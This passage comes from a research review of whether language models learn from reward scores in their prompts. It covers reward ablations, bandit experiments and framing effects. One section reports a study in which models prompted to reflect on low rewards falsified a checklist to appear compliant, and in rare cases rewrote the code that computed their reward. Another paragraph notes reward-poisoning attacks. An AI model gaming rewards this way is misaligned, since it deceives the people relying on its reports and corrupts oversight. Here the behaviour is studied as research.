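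Wang and colleagues therefore keep the attempts and their outcomes, but write new guidance for each new task when it seems likely to help and discard it afterwards. In seven of the nine combinations, this had a higher success rate than Reflexion and the other methods they tested. Their agents used the memory for new tasks, not retries of the same task, so the results may not apply to the loops that Kwon and colleagues studied.

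## What evidence is there that the score steers the model?

Scores in the prompt can change what a language model does. Song and colleagues report that performance dropped when they set every reward to zero, and that a score helped a model get closer to the wording of texts it had never seen. Other researchers found a signal inside Llama 3 70B that tracks unexpected outcomes, and the model played a simple game worse when they switched that signal off. Networks trained on records of reinforcement learning can find the rewarded actions even when those actions were rarely rewarded during training. But few of these studies tested flipped or random rewards, and some of the largest effects come from experiments that combined the score with other influences, such as a request to reflect.

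### GPT-4.1 and its own scores

Song and colleagues (ICLR 2026) kept their loop simple so that any improvement would come from the model. Their program does not filter or reorder past attempts by score or turn the scores into written advice, but it does add an instruction to each prompt. In the "preset" version, the instruction alternates between requesting an answer completely different from all earlier ones and requesting an answer that can earn a higher reward. In the "autonomous" version, every prompt includes both options and the model picks one.

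GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each Game of 24 puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The first two methods in the table had only one attempt per puzzle.

| Method | What guides the model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | Nothing | 6% |
| One long answer | Its own checks and retries within the answer | 47% |
| Reflexion | Its written reflections on scored attempts | 44% |
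| Self-Refine | Its written criticism of its last answer | 47% |
| Best-of-N | Nothing, since all attempts are independent | 49% |
| Past attempts with scores, autonomous | Scores and a choice of two instructions | 84% |
| Past attempts with scores, preset | Scores and alternating instructions | 90% |

GPT-4.1 also produced the scores, so the loop gave it no outside information about the puzzle. The prompt told the model not to try again within an answer, even if the result was wrong, so the scores may have helped by recording checks that it could not make while answering. In that case, the written scores would still have influenced later attempts, but the model would be using its own judgement in a more convenient form.

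In ScienceWorld, the simulator supplies the scores, so they carry information from outside the model. GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 points out of 100 with the preset instructions, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for Best-of-N. The margin over Self-Refine is small but several times the standard error.

Song and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write short passages in which each paragraph ended with a prescribed sentence. GPT-4.1 scored each passage for coherence from 1 to 10, and a separate automated judge compared passages from different methods. The passage from the 50th episode of the loop beat the best-scoring of 50 independent passages 93.8% of the time and Reflexion's best passage 59.5% of the time. The loop's last passage was used rather than its best, so these wins can't come from picking the best of many attempts. They could still come from the model seeing its earlier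 drafts, even without the scores.

### What happened without the scores

To test whether the scores mattered, Song and colleagues ran the loop with every reward set to zero. They also ran a version that always asked for a different answer and showed no rewards. Both versions did worse than the full method. A version that showed the true rewards and always asked for a better answer did about as well as the full method, so the instruction to explore was not essential.

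They plot these comparisons mainly as running maxima, with the raw curves in an appendix. A running maximum records the best result so far. If sₜ is the score of attempt t, then

Mₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ).

Mₜ can never fall, and it can rise without any learning. Suppose the model had a 6% chance of solving any puzzle on each attempt, the rate for a single short answer. Fifty independent attempts would then solve 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95% of the puzzles. Best-of-N solved only 49%, so the model's chance of success must have varied widely between puzzles, with every attempt failing on about half of them. One likely reason is that it kept trying the same first steps. Four numbers allow at most 36 first steps (six pairs, each with a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so an instruction to try something different could help a lot even if the model ignored the scores.

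The exploration-only version was meant to address this objection. It had the past attempts and the instruction to vary, but its running maximum was significantly lower than the full method's, so variety alone does not explain the result. However, this version also lacked the instruction to build on earlier attempts. When the prompt asks for something completely different, a model might not make the small correction that would fix an attempt with a good opening and a wrong last step.

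Setting the rewards to zero is a cleaner test because the prompt keeps its reward field. The drop in performance is evidence that scores influence the model. But in the Game of 24, a zero means that 24 can't be reached, so some of the drop may come from wrongly marking good steps as dead ends rather than from losing useful scores. Song and colleagues give no figure for the drop and list no condition with flipped or random rewards. Kwon and colleagues tested both, and most of the improvement remained.

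Song and colleagues also tried their method on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, using several open models and a separate model to supply the scores. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 33.3% of the HMMT problems with their method, 23.3% with Reflexion and 16.7% with Self-Refine. With extended reasoning, their method tied with Reflexion on HMMT and did slightly worse than Self-Refine on AIME. These results show that the method can compete with others, but Song and colleagues did not vary the rewards in these comparisons.

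### Guessing abstracts the model has never read

A model that can recognise a good answer may not need the score. Song and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the model's own judgement should be much less useful. They gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 research papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write each paper's abstract. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which is roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that also appears in the model's version.

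The model can judge whether an abstract suits a title, but only the score shows which of several plausible abstracts is closest to the real one. If versions that mention a new benchmark tend to score higher, the real abstract probably mentions one too. Each new version changes many words at once, so the model would have to compare many attempts to work out which changes helped.

After 200 rounds, the loop reached an overlap of 0.59. Self-Refine levelled off at 0.45 and Reflexion at 0.46. The best of 1,024 independent abstracts reached only 0.44, even though the experimenters used the true score to select it. This comparison is Song and colleagues' strongest evidence, because the loop did better than a search with five times as many attempts, on a task where the model could not have remembered the answer.

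The model could nevertheless raise its score without using it as feedback. ROUGE-recall does not penalise extra words, so a longer abstract that combines the vocabulary of several earlier ones will usually score higher. Suppose the real abstract has 100 distinct words, and two attempts each contain 44 of them, with 30 in common. Merging the two would give 58, which is close to the final result. Self-Refine also works from earlier text and did not improve this way, which counts against this explanation. But it revises according to the model's own criticism, which may not favour adding more terms.

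The description of this experiment does not mention a run in which the model was given its past abstracts without scores, or with false ones. Flipping the scores would be especially informative here, because a model that merged its earlier abstracts would still improve, while one that followed the scores would move away from the real wording and could do little to correct this with its own judgement.

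### Attention to the reward

Song and colleagues also looked for signs of the reward inside a model. The model's attention heads are components that determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes to processing the current part. If the model uses rewards to choose what to imitate, some heads might draw more on attempts with high rewards.

One experiment used Qwen3-32B and 100 writing tasks. For each task, one prompt contained five earlier attempts, each randomly labelled with a reward of 1 or 10. A second prompt contained the same attempts, all with a reward of 1. For each attention head in the last 32 layers, the experiment measured how much attention each attempt received in the first prompt, subtracted the amount in the second, and correlated this difference with the attempt's reward label in the first prompt.

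Attention had a statistically significant correlation with the reward in 597 of the 2,048 heads (29.1%), compared with about 102 (5%) expected by chance. It rose with the reward in 249 of them and fell in 348. Song and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from both success and failure. Because they assigned the reward labels at random, the quality of the attempts can't explain the pattern, so the labels themselves must have changed the attention.

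The count does not measure how large the changes were. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. Some heads may also respond to the number itself, whatever it stands for. An experimenter could test this by keeping the same 1s and 10s but calling them page numbers.

Even a strong response to the reward in the model's attention heads would not show that the reward affects the answer. The model could represent the difference between a score of 10 and a score of 1 and still produce the same answer, because later layers don't use the difference or because other influences outweigh it. Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the model processes the reward but that its effect on behaviour is small is consistent with this possibility. To connect attention with behaviour, researchers would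 have to disable the heads that track reward and check whether the model's answers get worse.

### Switching off a learning signal

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did an experiment of this kind with a different signal. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect from taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates the temporal difference error,

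δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate. Suppose it expected 5 points from a final move and got 9. The error is 4, and if the fraction is 0.1, the new estimate is 5.4. Moves that lead to this situation then become more attractive too, even if they earn nothing themselves.

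Llama 3 70B played a game with two choices per episode. Going left led to an apple and going right to an orange, with no points for either. A second choice between left and right then earned a fixed number of points. The prompt contained all the earlier episodes, and the first seven used random moves. The meanings of "apple" and "orange" give no clue to where the points are, so the model had to learn from the rewards. It scored significantly above chance and often found the best route. Llama 3 8B stayed roughly at chance.

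Demircan and colleagues compared the choices of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three simple models of behaviour. A learner that used temporal difference errors fitted best, ahead of one that considered only immediate rewards. A model that repeated its most frequent past choices fitted worse than chance, so simple repetition does not explain Llama's choices in this game.

Researchers looked for the error signal inside Llama by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. When the researchers set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama performed significantly worse and its choices looked less like the reward learner's. Setting the least related feature in the same layer to zero did not make Llama's choices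 look less like the reward learner's.

This is causal evidence, but the feature tracks surprise, not reward alone. It also jumped when the game took the player to an unexpected place. Demircan and colleagues found similar error signals in a separate task with no rewards, where Llama predicted the next word in a sequence generated by a hidden network of links. Disabling one of these signals lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, out of a possible 25%. Llama may therefore learn from rewards through a general mechanism for learning from surprises.

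Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards themselves in another task. They recorded 50 simple agents learning to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, with +1 point for reaching it and −1 for any other move. Llama predicted each agent's next move from these records. It predicted the same moves better with the true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards didn't affect its predictions while the agents were still exploring, but made its later predictions worse.

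Swapping the plus and minus signs had a smaller effect than removing the rewards. That makes sense for a predictor, because the goal was still the only square with a different score, and the agent kept heading for it. A player trying to maximise the displayed points would have been misled. Llama was predicting another agent's moves, so the results show that it used the rewards as information, but not that it would have pursued them itself.

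### Models trained to learn from rewards

Networks trained specifically to improve from rewards in their context serve as a positive control, a case where the effect should appear if the method can detect it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe such a network in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved the history of its actions and rewards, from early mistakes to later successes. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the history so far. Because the actions in the histories get better over time, the network has to reproduce that improvement to predict them accurately.

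Laskin and colleagues tested their network on a bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses among several arms and has to find out which ones give rewards. Each game had ten arms and 100 choices. During training, the reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in the test it was under even-numbered arms 95% of the time. A network that ignored the rewards in the test would keep choosing odd-numbered arms, as it had learned to do in training, and mostly lose. Their network still learned in the reversed games, and did better there than a network trained by another method, RL². A network trained only on the moves of experts did poorly in both kinds of game, presumably because experts' records contain no learning to imitate.

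The reversal changes which arms are good, but the rewards stay accurate, so it is not a flipped-reward test. It is still strong evidence that the score steers the model, because only the rewards in the context distinguish a good arm from a bad one. In some other tasks, such as easy programming problems, the model can recognise a good answer without them.

*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) formally defines what algorithm distillation should achieve. The ideal network assigns each action the same probability as the original algorithm would, for every history that the algorithm could have produced. If an experimenter flips each reward as it arrives, the network faces a different bandit and should favor whichever arm now appears to give more reward. But if the experimenter edits the scores in a finished history, the result may be a history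 that no learning algorithm would produce, such as 50 choices in a row of an arm that never appears to give a reward. The theory does not specify what even a perfectly trained network would do after such a history.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer by showing it a record of random exploration and asking for the best next move. In new 5 × 5 grids with a hidden reward, it achieved close to the maximum return after seeing the reward only once. In over 60% of tests, it also took shortcuts through squares it had not visited, compared with 2% by chance.

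On the grids, the network that Fang and Rajan studied seemed to build a map, work out the direction of the goal and move that way. They found neither a usable set of reward estimates inside it nor a search along the path to the goal. When they removed the rewards, the map hardly changed. A network can therefore depend on reward to choose its moves even though most of what it extracts from its context has nothing to do with reward. This network also learned from reward without using a textbook algorithm, so searching for such algorithms inside language models may miss how they learn.

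Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, applied similar training to ordinary language models. Their models played games such as Minesweeper and Wordle three times in a row under the same hidden conditions. The training rewarded the total number of wins, so gathering information in early games could help the models win later ones. The researchers then tested the models on two games not used in training, finding a way through a maze and guessing a secret sequence in Mastermind.

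Training can evidently make a language model much better at using its own experience. By the third episode, a version of Qwen3-8B trained across episodes succeeded in 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind games, gains of 33 and 32 percentage points over the original model. A version trained to win single episodes succeeded in 45% of mazes and 21% of Mastermind games. After failing a first maze, the model trained across episodes explored an average of 4.7 new positions in its next try, compared with 1.6 for the original model.

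But the games provide more than a reward. The maze player sees which directions are open, and the Mastermind player receives clues after each guess. Lin and colleagues' main experiments never remove or corrupt the reward, so they do not show whether the models needed a score on top of these observations.

Researchers have also corrupted rewards to study security, since poisoned rewards are a danger only to a learner that uses them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who alters the rewards that a trained network receives, and develops a training method to resist this. The experiments cover bandits and tasks with several steps, and include attackers who adapt to the network. The networks, like those Fang and Rajan used, learn from examples of the best action. The paper leaves out networks trained on learning histories, partly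 because it is hard to collect histories that show improvement while someone is corrupting the rewards.

### When reflection leads a model to cheat

In most of the programming experiments, the reward favours what the model would try to do anyway. By contrast, in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied tasks in which a high score required misconduct. In one, the user asks the model whether every item on a checklist was complete before an expensive experiment began. The model had not completed some of the items it was responsible for. It earns the high reward only if it alters the checklist so that the work appears to be done.

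After an attempt with a low reward, the experimenters showed the model its score and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The attempt and the reflection stayed in the prompt for the next try. GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 separate first attempts, but cheated in 2% of the sequences with reflection, or about ten of 512. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of first attempts. With reflection, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview cheated in up to 97% of sequences. The more capable models generally cheated more often and after fewer rounds.

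A sequence counts toward these figures if any of its attempts succeeds, so repeated chances account for some of the increase. They can't account for most of it, because at GPT-4o's rate of 0.2%, five independent attempts would produce cheating in about 1% of sequences. Reflection in the prompt alone never led a model to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. GPT-4o mini did so only after McKee-Reid and colleagues had also trained it on successful attempts found through reflection, and even then it did so rarely, in two of three training runs.

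The results are good evidence that feedback can move a model away from its usual behaviour. If the model had only copied its earlier attempts, it would have stayed honest, because those attempts were honest. The model's own judgement would also have favoured an accurate report, at least at first.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* does not isolate the effect of the score from the effect of the reflection. It describes no condition with reflection and a random reward, or with a reward and no reflection. Deleting the number would not separate the two effects either, because the model was asked to reflect only after a low reward and could infer from the request alone that its honest answer had failed.

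## Do models respond to the number or to the words around it?

A reward in a prompt usually consists of a number and a name, such as "reward" or "success rate", and sometimes comes with an instruction about how to use it. Most experiments that flipped the rewards for repeated attempts changed only the number. When Kwon and colleagues expressed the rewards as words, flipping them lowered performance on a benchmark where flipping the numbers had made no clear difference. Models can learn from numbers in games where payoffs are the only guide, but rewording the text around the same numbers can reverse a model's choices. No published experiment seems to have varied the number, the name and the instruction independently.

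### How the wording differs between studies

Kwon and colleagues used one prompt for programming and one for ScienceWorld, and only the ScienceWorld prompt includes instructions on what to do with the scores. The prompts call the scores "unit test success rates" for programming and "cumulative returns" for ScienceWorld, and the scales differ. A success rate of 0.6 is easy to interpret, but a return of −35 could be very bad or fairly good, depending on the range of possible returns.

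Monea and colleagues turned their yes-or-no rewards into sentences, partly so that the model would not have to interpret exact numbers. Song and colleagues instead gave the model a number, which they describe as its only supervision, but they put the word "Reward" in front of it, which already implies that more is better. *TextBandit* (2025), a benchmark of games with two to five options, uses no numbers in its feedback. After each choice, the model reads "You earned a token" or "You did not earn a token", and it has to work out from many such sentences that, for example, one option earns a token 65% of the time and another 30%.

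### When the reward is a word

Kwon and colleagues repeated their ScienceWorld experiment with their four verbal scores, from "failure" to "success". With true rewards, the model did about as well with words as with numbers. With flipped verbal scores, it did worse than with true ones and clearly worse than with flipped numbers. But its performance did not fall steadily from episode to episode, so the model was not simply pursuing whatever was labeled a success in the prompt.

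Since the words carry less information than the numbers, the larger effect of flipping them probably comes from their meaning. Kwon and colleagues suggest that better wording could help models read rewards. The words may also have exaggerated small differences between scores. If the four labels cover equal parts of a scale from −100 to 100, a score of −5 is a "partial failure" and a score of 5 is a "partial success".

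The replay measurements on programming tasks suggest the opposite. The leave-one-out value in the table is the increase in a program's log probability per token when the prompt includes that program.

| True rewards shown as | Leave-one-out, worst program | Leave-one-out, best program | Replay of worst | Replay of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Numbers | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
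| Words | 0.404 | 0.151 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Adding numbers lowered the worst program's value by 0.056, compared with 0.012 for adding words. For the best program, adding words moved the value slightly in the wrong direction. On these tasks, numbers seem to have influenced the model more than words did, though all the effects are small.

The two results suggest that wording can change how much a reward matters, but not that words generally work better than numbers. A success rate may be so easy to read that replacing it with four words only loses detail, whereas a ScienceWorld return may be easier to use when put into words. But the experiments also differ in other ways. The ScienceWorld memory accumulated over ten episodes, which could have amplified a small effect, and its prompt told the model to imitate good attempts. The comparison would have been more direct if Kwon and colleagues had flipped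 the words on the programming tasks.

### More feedback than a single score

Richer feedback can help because it contains more information, regardless of its wording. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to control ten agents in two grid games, then revised them three times. In one condition, the model received its last program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each.

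The additional measures helped in Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples but must also clean a river so that the apples grow. Gemini's programs earned a total of 2.75 points per time step with the measures and 1.79 without them, and Claude's earned 1.37 and 1.14. In Gathering, where agents only compete for apples, the measures made almost no difference.

Gallego's explanation is that a low reward in Cleanup can result from either too few cleaners or too many, which need opposite corrections, and the equality and sustainability figures help to distinguish the two cases. This is plausible, though there were only three runs per condition and the results for Gemini overlapped. An experimenter could test whether the names of the measures also mattered by showing the same figures under meaningless names and without definitions.

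### Games where only the payoff helps

Bandit games suit the question better than programming does, because if nothing else in the prompt favours an option, the model can identify the better ones only from the payoffs.

Early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on games such as choosing among five buttons, where the best button paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt that listed every past round, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of runs. The experimenters varied the prompt in 32 ways, and only one combination of model and prompt explored well. That prompt gave GPT-4 a hint to explore and a summary of each button's average payoff, and had it reason in writing before choosing. The same prompt failed when the raw list of rounds replaced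 the summary, even though the averages can be calculated from the list.

Newer models find the better option more reliably but rarely try the other one. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets for 100 rounds. Each visit yielded 100 gold coins or nothing. When planet X yielded coins 75% of the time and planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds with the least random settings, and switched after 1% to 10% of losses.

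Those percentages overstate what the models learned from the rewards, because the models almost always started with X. The games in which both planets gave a reward 25% of the time are better evidence. With the same settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% or more of the runs, but that planet was often Y. Early rewards had evidently moved the models away from X in many runs, and the models then mostly stayed with Y.

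### The same dollars in different words

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that wording matters. The model played a game with eight slot machines, whose average payoffs ranged from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. During learning, the machines always appeared in the same pairs, such as $15 with $18 and $21 with $24, and the prompt included the payoffs from both machines. The model then chose between new pairings. It received no further feedback, but the full record of earlier payoffs stayed in its prompt.

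By the fifth presentation of the original pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time. But when offered a choice between the $18 and $21 machines, it usually chose the $18 one, which had been the better machine in its original pair. The table shows how often it chose the higher-paying machine in three such pairings, with 30 runs per condition.

| Change to the prompt | $21 or $18 | $27 or $24 | $33 or $30 |
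|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Asks for a rating of feelings about each machine | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| Lists each payoff on its own line, without round numbers | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| Asks for an estimate of each machine's payoff | 97% | 100% | 80% |
| Adds how much more or less each machine paid than its partner | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The payoffs came from the same distributions in every row, yet the model's preference reversed. Llama 2 70B was less biased with the standard prompt, but with the added comparisons it chose the $18 machine over the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs. The prompts didn't include the model's earlier choices, so it can't have been repeating them.

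In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the same three researchers describe such choices with a formula that mixes two ways of reading a payoff:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value is the payoff's position between the lowest and highest in the whole game, from 0 to 1. The relative value is its position among the payoffs in that round, so in a pair the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Based on average payoffs, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21, or 0.14, and a relative value of 1, while the $21 machine has 0.29 and 0. The $18 machine therefore scores higher than the $21 machine if ω is above 0.125, and higher than the $33 machine if ω is above about 0.42. A model with an ω of 0.2 would make the $3 mistake of choosing the $18 machine over the $21 one, but not the $15 mistake of choosing it over the $33 one. This fits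 GPT-4 Turbo, which chose the $33 machine over the $18 one 90% of the time with the standard prompt.

That second study covered five games and four models, with payoffs in euros, points or dollars. Adding explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it on all possible pairings from 77.1% to 73.4%. The games differed in many ways besides the payoff unit, so the results don't show whether the unit's name mattered.

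### Payoffs below zero and misleading names

Under the formula above, subtracting the same amount from every payoff should change nothing, because each payoff keeps its position in the range. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that it can change behaviour considerably. They gave models ten turns to choose among three options with payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In another version, they subtracted 100 from each payoff, giving −25, −50 and −75. They also divided both sets of payoffs by 100.

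Regret is the reward a player misses by not always choosing the best option, measured here on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best) to 1 (always choosing the worst). A player who tried each option once and then stayed with the best would score 0.15. The table gives the regret of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, in a version where the options were fields to plant. The fields' names were either random strings or misleading labels, with the worst field called "Highest Reward" and the best "Lowest Reward".

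| Payoffs | Regret, random names | Regret, misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 50, 25 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| −25, −50, −75 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The numbers evidently have associations, as words do. OLMo tended to stay with a payoff of 25 because it looks like a gain, whereas −75 looks like a loss and led it to try another field. With positive payoffs and random names, OLMo tried an average of only 1.4 of the three fields in ten turns. In most runs it never saw a better number, so its high regret doesn't mean that it ignored one.

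Austin and colleagues also set the first payoff to each value from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded whether the model switched on the next turn. OLMo and Qwen3-32B were much more likely to switch after a negative payoff, but the size of the payoff had no consistent effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed this pattern only in a game about recommending clothes, when the options were named after real garments. It could reason at length before choosing, while the other two had a limit of 150 tokens. Each condition in the main experiment had only ten runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

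Instructions also affected whether models followed the numbers or the names. In the clothing game with misleading rank names, OLMo chose the worst option on every turn of every run. A warning that names might be misleading lowered its regret from 1.00 to 0.87, and adding "Make sure to explore" lowered it to 0.25. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.90, 0.78 and 0.19. The instruction to explore doesn't identify the best option, so once these models had seen the other payoffs, they mostly followed the numbers despite the names.

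Multiplying payoffs had less effect in a test with GPT-5 mini. *I-CALM* (2026) stated the payoffs in the prompt before each of 14,267 factual questions, offering 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining to answer. When all three were multiplied by 10, the share of questions the model answered fell from 68.9% to 64.0% with one prompt and from 56.4% to 54.9% with another. The paper reasonably describes the effect as relatively small, though a drop of 4.9 points is too large to be sampling error with so many questions. The model was told the payoffs in advance, so the test did not involve learning from past ones.

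Wording had much larger effects in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), where models chose between a safe and a risky option. Without further information, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time when the prompt was worded in terms of gains and 38% when it was worded in terms of losses. With the most information, it chose the safe option 96% of the time under the loss wording. Most of the models became less sensitive to wording when they had more information, but GPT-4o-mini's gap between the two wordings was 60 points without the information and 66 with it.

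### Payoffs that reverse midway

A model that follows payoffs should change its choices when the payoffs change during a game. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave models made-up words such as "baf" and "teq" and asked them to answer "left" or "right". Correct answers earned $25 or $5 and wrong ones nothing. The correct answers for all the words switched sides together from time to time, without notice. A player who understood this could reverse their answers to all the other words after a single $0.

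Some models made this inference. In sessions that showed it, open models from the Llama and Qwen families answered about 80% of the next words correctly after one error, compared with over 90% for people. The 80% is partly a result of selection, because a session counted as showing inference only if accuracy on that next word was above chance. Such sessions were less common for models than for people, and more common for larger models. Since the words were meaningless, the models must have learned the answers from the payoffs. But they only needed to distinguish money from no money, so the experiment doesn't show whether they responded to the amount.

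Other models adapted less well. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model intended to simulate participants in psychology experiments, on a choice between two options that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time. The probabilities swapped after 50 rounds. After the swap, Centaur moved only weakly towards the better option, and in some runs not at all. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models sorted cards by a rule that changed without notice and received verbal feedback such as "incorrect". All the models except DeepSeek made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by choosing at random, while people did the reverse.

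A model that sticks with an old choice after the payoffs change may still be learning from them. Suppose a player has chosen an option that wins 80% of the time for 50 rounds and won 40 times. If the option's win rate then drops to 20% and the player keeps choosing it, its overall average will take about another 50 rounds to fall to 50%. A model that averaged its whole history would therefore be slow to switch even if it read every payoff correctly. This is one reason *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* recommends comparing different ways of storing the past when testing whether models adapt to change.

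### An experiment that would separate number, name and instruction

A crossed design would vary each part of the reward while keeping the others fixed. Suppose a model sees the results of ten plays on each of two slot machines, with values near 80 for machine J and near 20 for machine K, and must choose one for the next round. The prompt labels the values "reward", "penalty" or a made-up word such as "zorp", and either includes or omits a statement that lower values are better. Repeating these six prompts with the machines' values swapped makes twelve and cancels any preference for either letter.

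The table shows what three simple models would choose. One always picks the higher number, another goes by the name alone, and the third follows the stated meaning, or the name if no meaning is stated.

| Name | Stated meaning | Follows the number | Follows the name | Follows the stated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | None | J | J | J |
| Penalty | None | J | K | K |
| Zorp | None | J | Either | Either |
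| Reward | Lower is better | J | J | K |
| Penalty | Lower is better | J | K | K |
| Zorp | Lower is better | J | Either | K |

In the "penalty" prompt with no stated meaning, the number favours J and the word favours K. Suppose a real model chooses J 90% of the time when the values are rewards and 30% of the time when they are penalties. If it follows the name in a share w of its choices, follows the higher number in a share n, and guesses in the rest, then

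n + w + (1 − n − w)/2 = 0.9 and n + (1 − n − w)/2 = 0.3.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w = 0.6, and then n = 0.2, so the word would have three times as much influence as the number. The "zorp" prompt provides a check, because a model that guesses when the name is meaningless should choose J 60% of the time. A higher figure would suggest that the model treats larger numbers as better unless a familiar word indicates otherwise.

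Austin and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, varying both the payoffs and the names of the options. But they always called the payoff a reward in their prompts and told the model to maximise it. The crossed test should use only positive values, since a minus sign has an effect of its own. It should also show the model the results of both machines, so that a failure to explore can't be mistaken for a failure to read the numbers.

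The same design would work with a memory of past programs, from which a model could infer what an unfamiliar name such as "zorp" means. If the programs that obviously work have a zorp of 20 and the obviously broken ones have 80, a model that can read code has evidence that lower is better. The experimenter could then test whether the model uses zorp to choose between two programs that are too complicated for it to judge.

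## Why do the studies disagree, and what can an unchanged curve prove?

No single difference between the studies explains their conflicting results. The best-supported explanation is that scores matter more when the model can't judge an attempt for itself. The wording of the reward, the size of the model and how researchers measure success may also contribute, but there is less evidence for these. A curve that stays the same when rewards are flipped or randomized doesn't rule out a moderate effect. A model that ignores a false score might also still use a true one when it needs it.

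| | Monea and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting queries into categories | Programming, science simulation | Game of 24, writing, science simulation |
| Same problem again? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Form of reward | Sentences | Numbers, with one test of words | Numbers |
| Models in the reward tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B and five others | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
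| Change to the reward | Removed, inverted | Flipped, random, removed | Set to zero, removed |
| Effect | Removal cost 15 to 19 points | Removal cost 1 to 4 points, which could be chance | Lower best-so-far results, with the size only plotted |

### New inputs or the same problem again

When the problem changes every time, copying an old answer helps less, so the model has more to gain from using the feedback. This could explain why feedback had more effect on Monea and colleagues' model than on Kwon and colleagues'. But new inputs don't guarantee that feedback will have an effect. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), language models chose which genes to switch off in simulated laboratory experiments. The aim was to find "hits", genes whose loss has a large effect on some property of a cell. In each of five rounds, the model saw the earlier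 results and chose 128 genes from a list of more than 18,000. In a control condition, the researchers randomly reassigned the results among the genes. The table gives the number of hits, averaged over five datasets.

| Model | Hits with real results | Hits with reassigned results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Choosing 640 genes at random would find about 31 hits, so the two small models had almost no performance to lose. Claude found many more, evidently because of what it already knew about genes, and false results did not lower its performance. The real results contained useful information, since LinUCB, the algorithm that also learned the banking task, averaged 45 hits using Llama's embeddings of the genes and 54 using Qwen's.

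Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues note in *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) that studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether language models learn from such results. They trained a separate network to use the labels that identify earlier hits. In one round of one experiment, the network found 11 hits among 100 genes with the labels and 7 without them.

An effect doesn't seem to require new inputs either, since Song and colleagues saw performance drop on repeated problems when they set the scores to zero.

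### Whether the model can judge an attempt without the score

There is better evidence that a score matters when the model has no other way to tell good attempts from bad ones. When the category names were meaningless, Monea and colleagues' models learned only when there was a reward. In one such run, Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6%.

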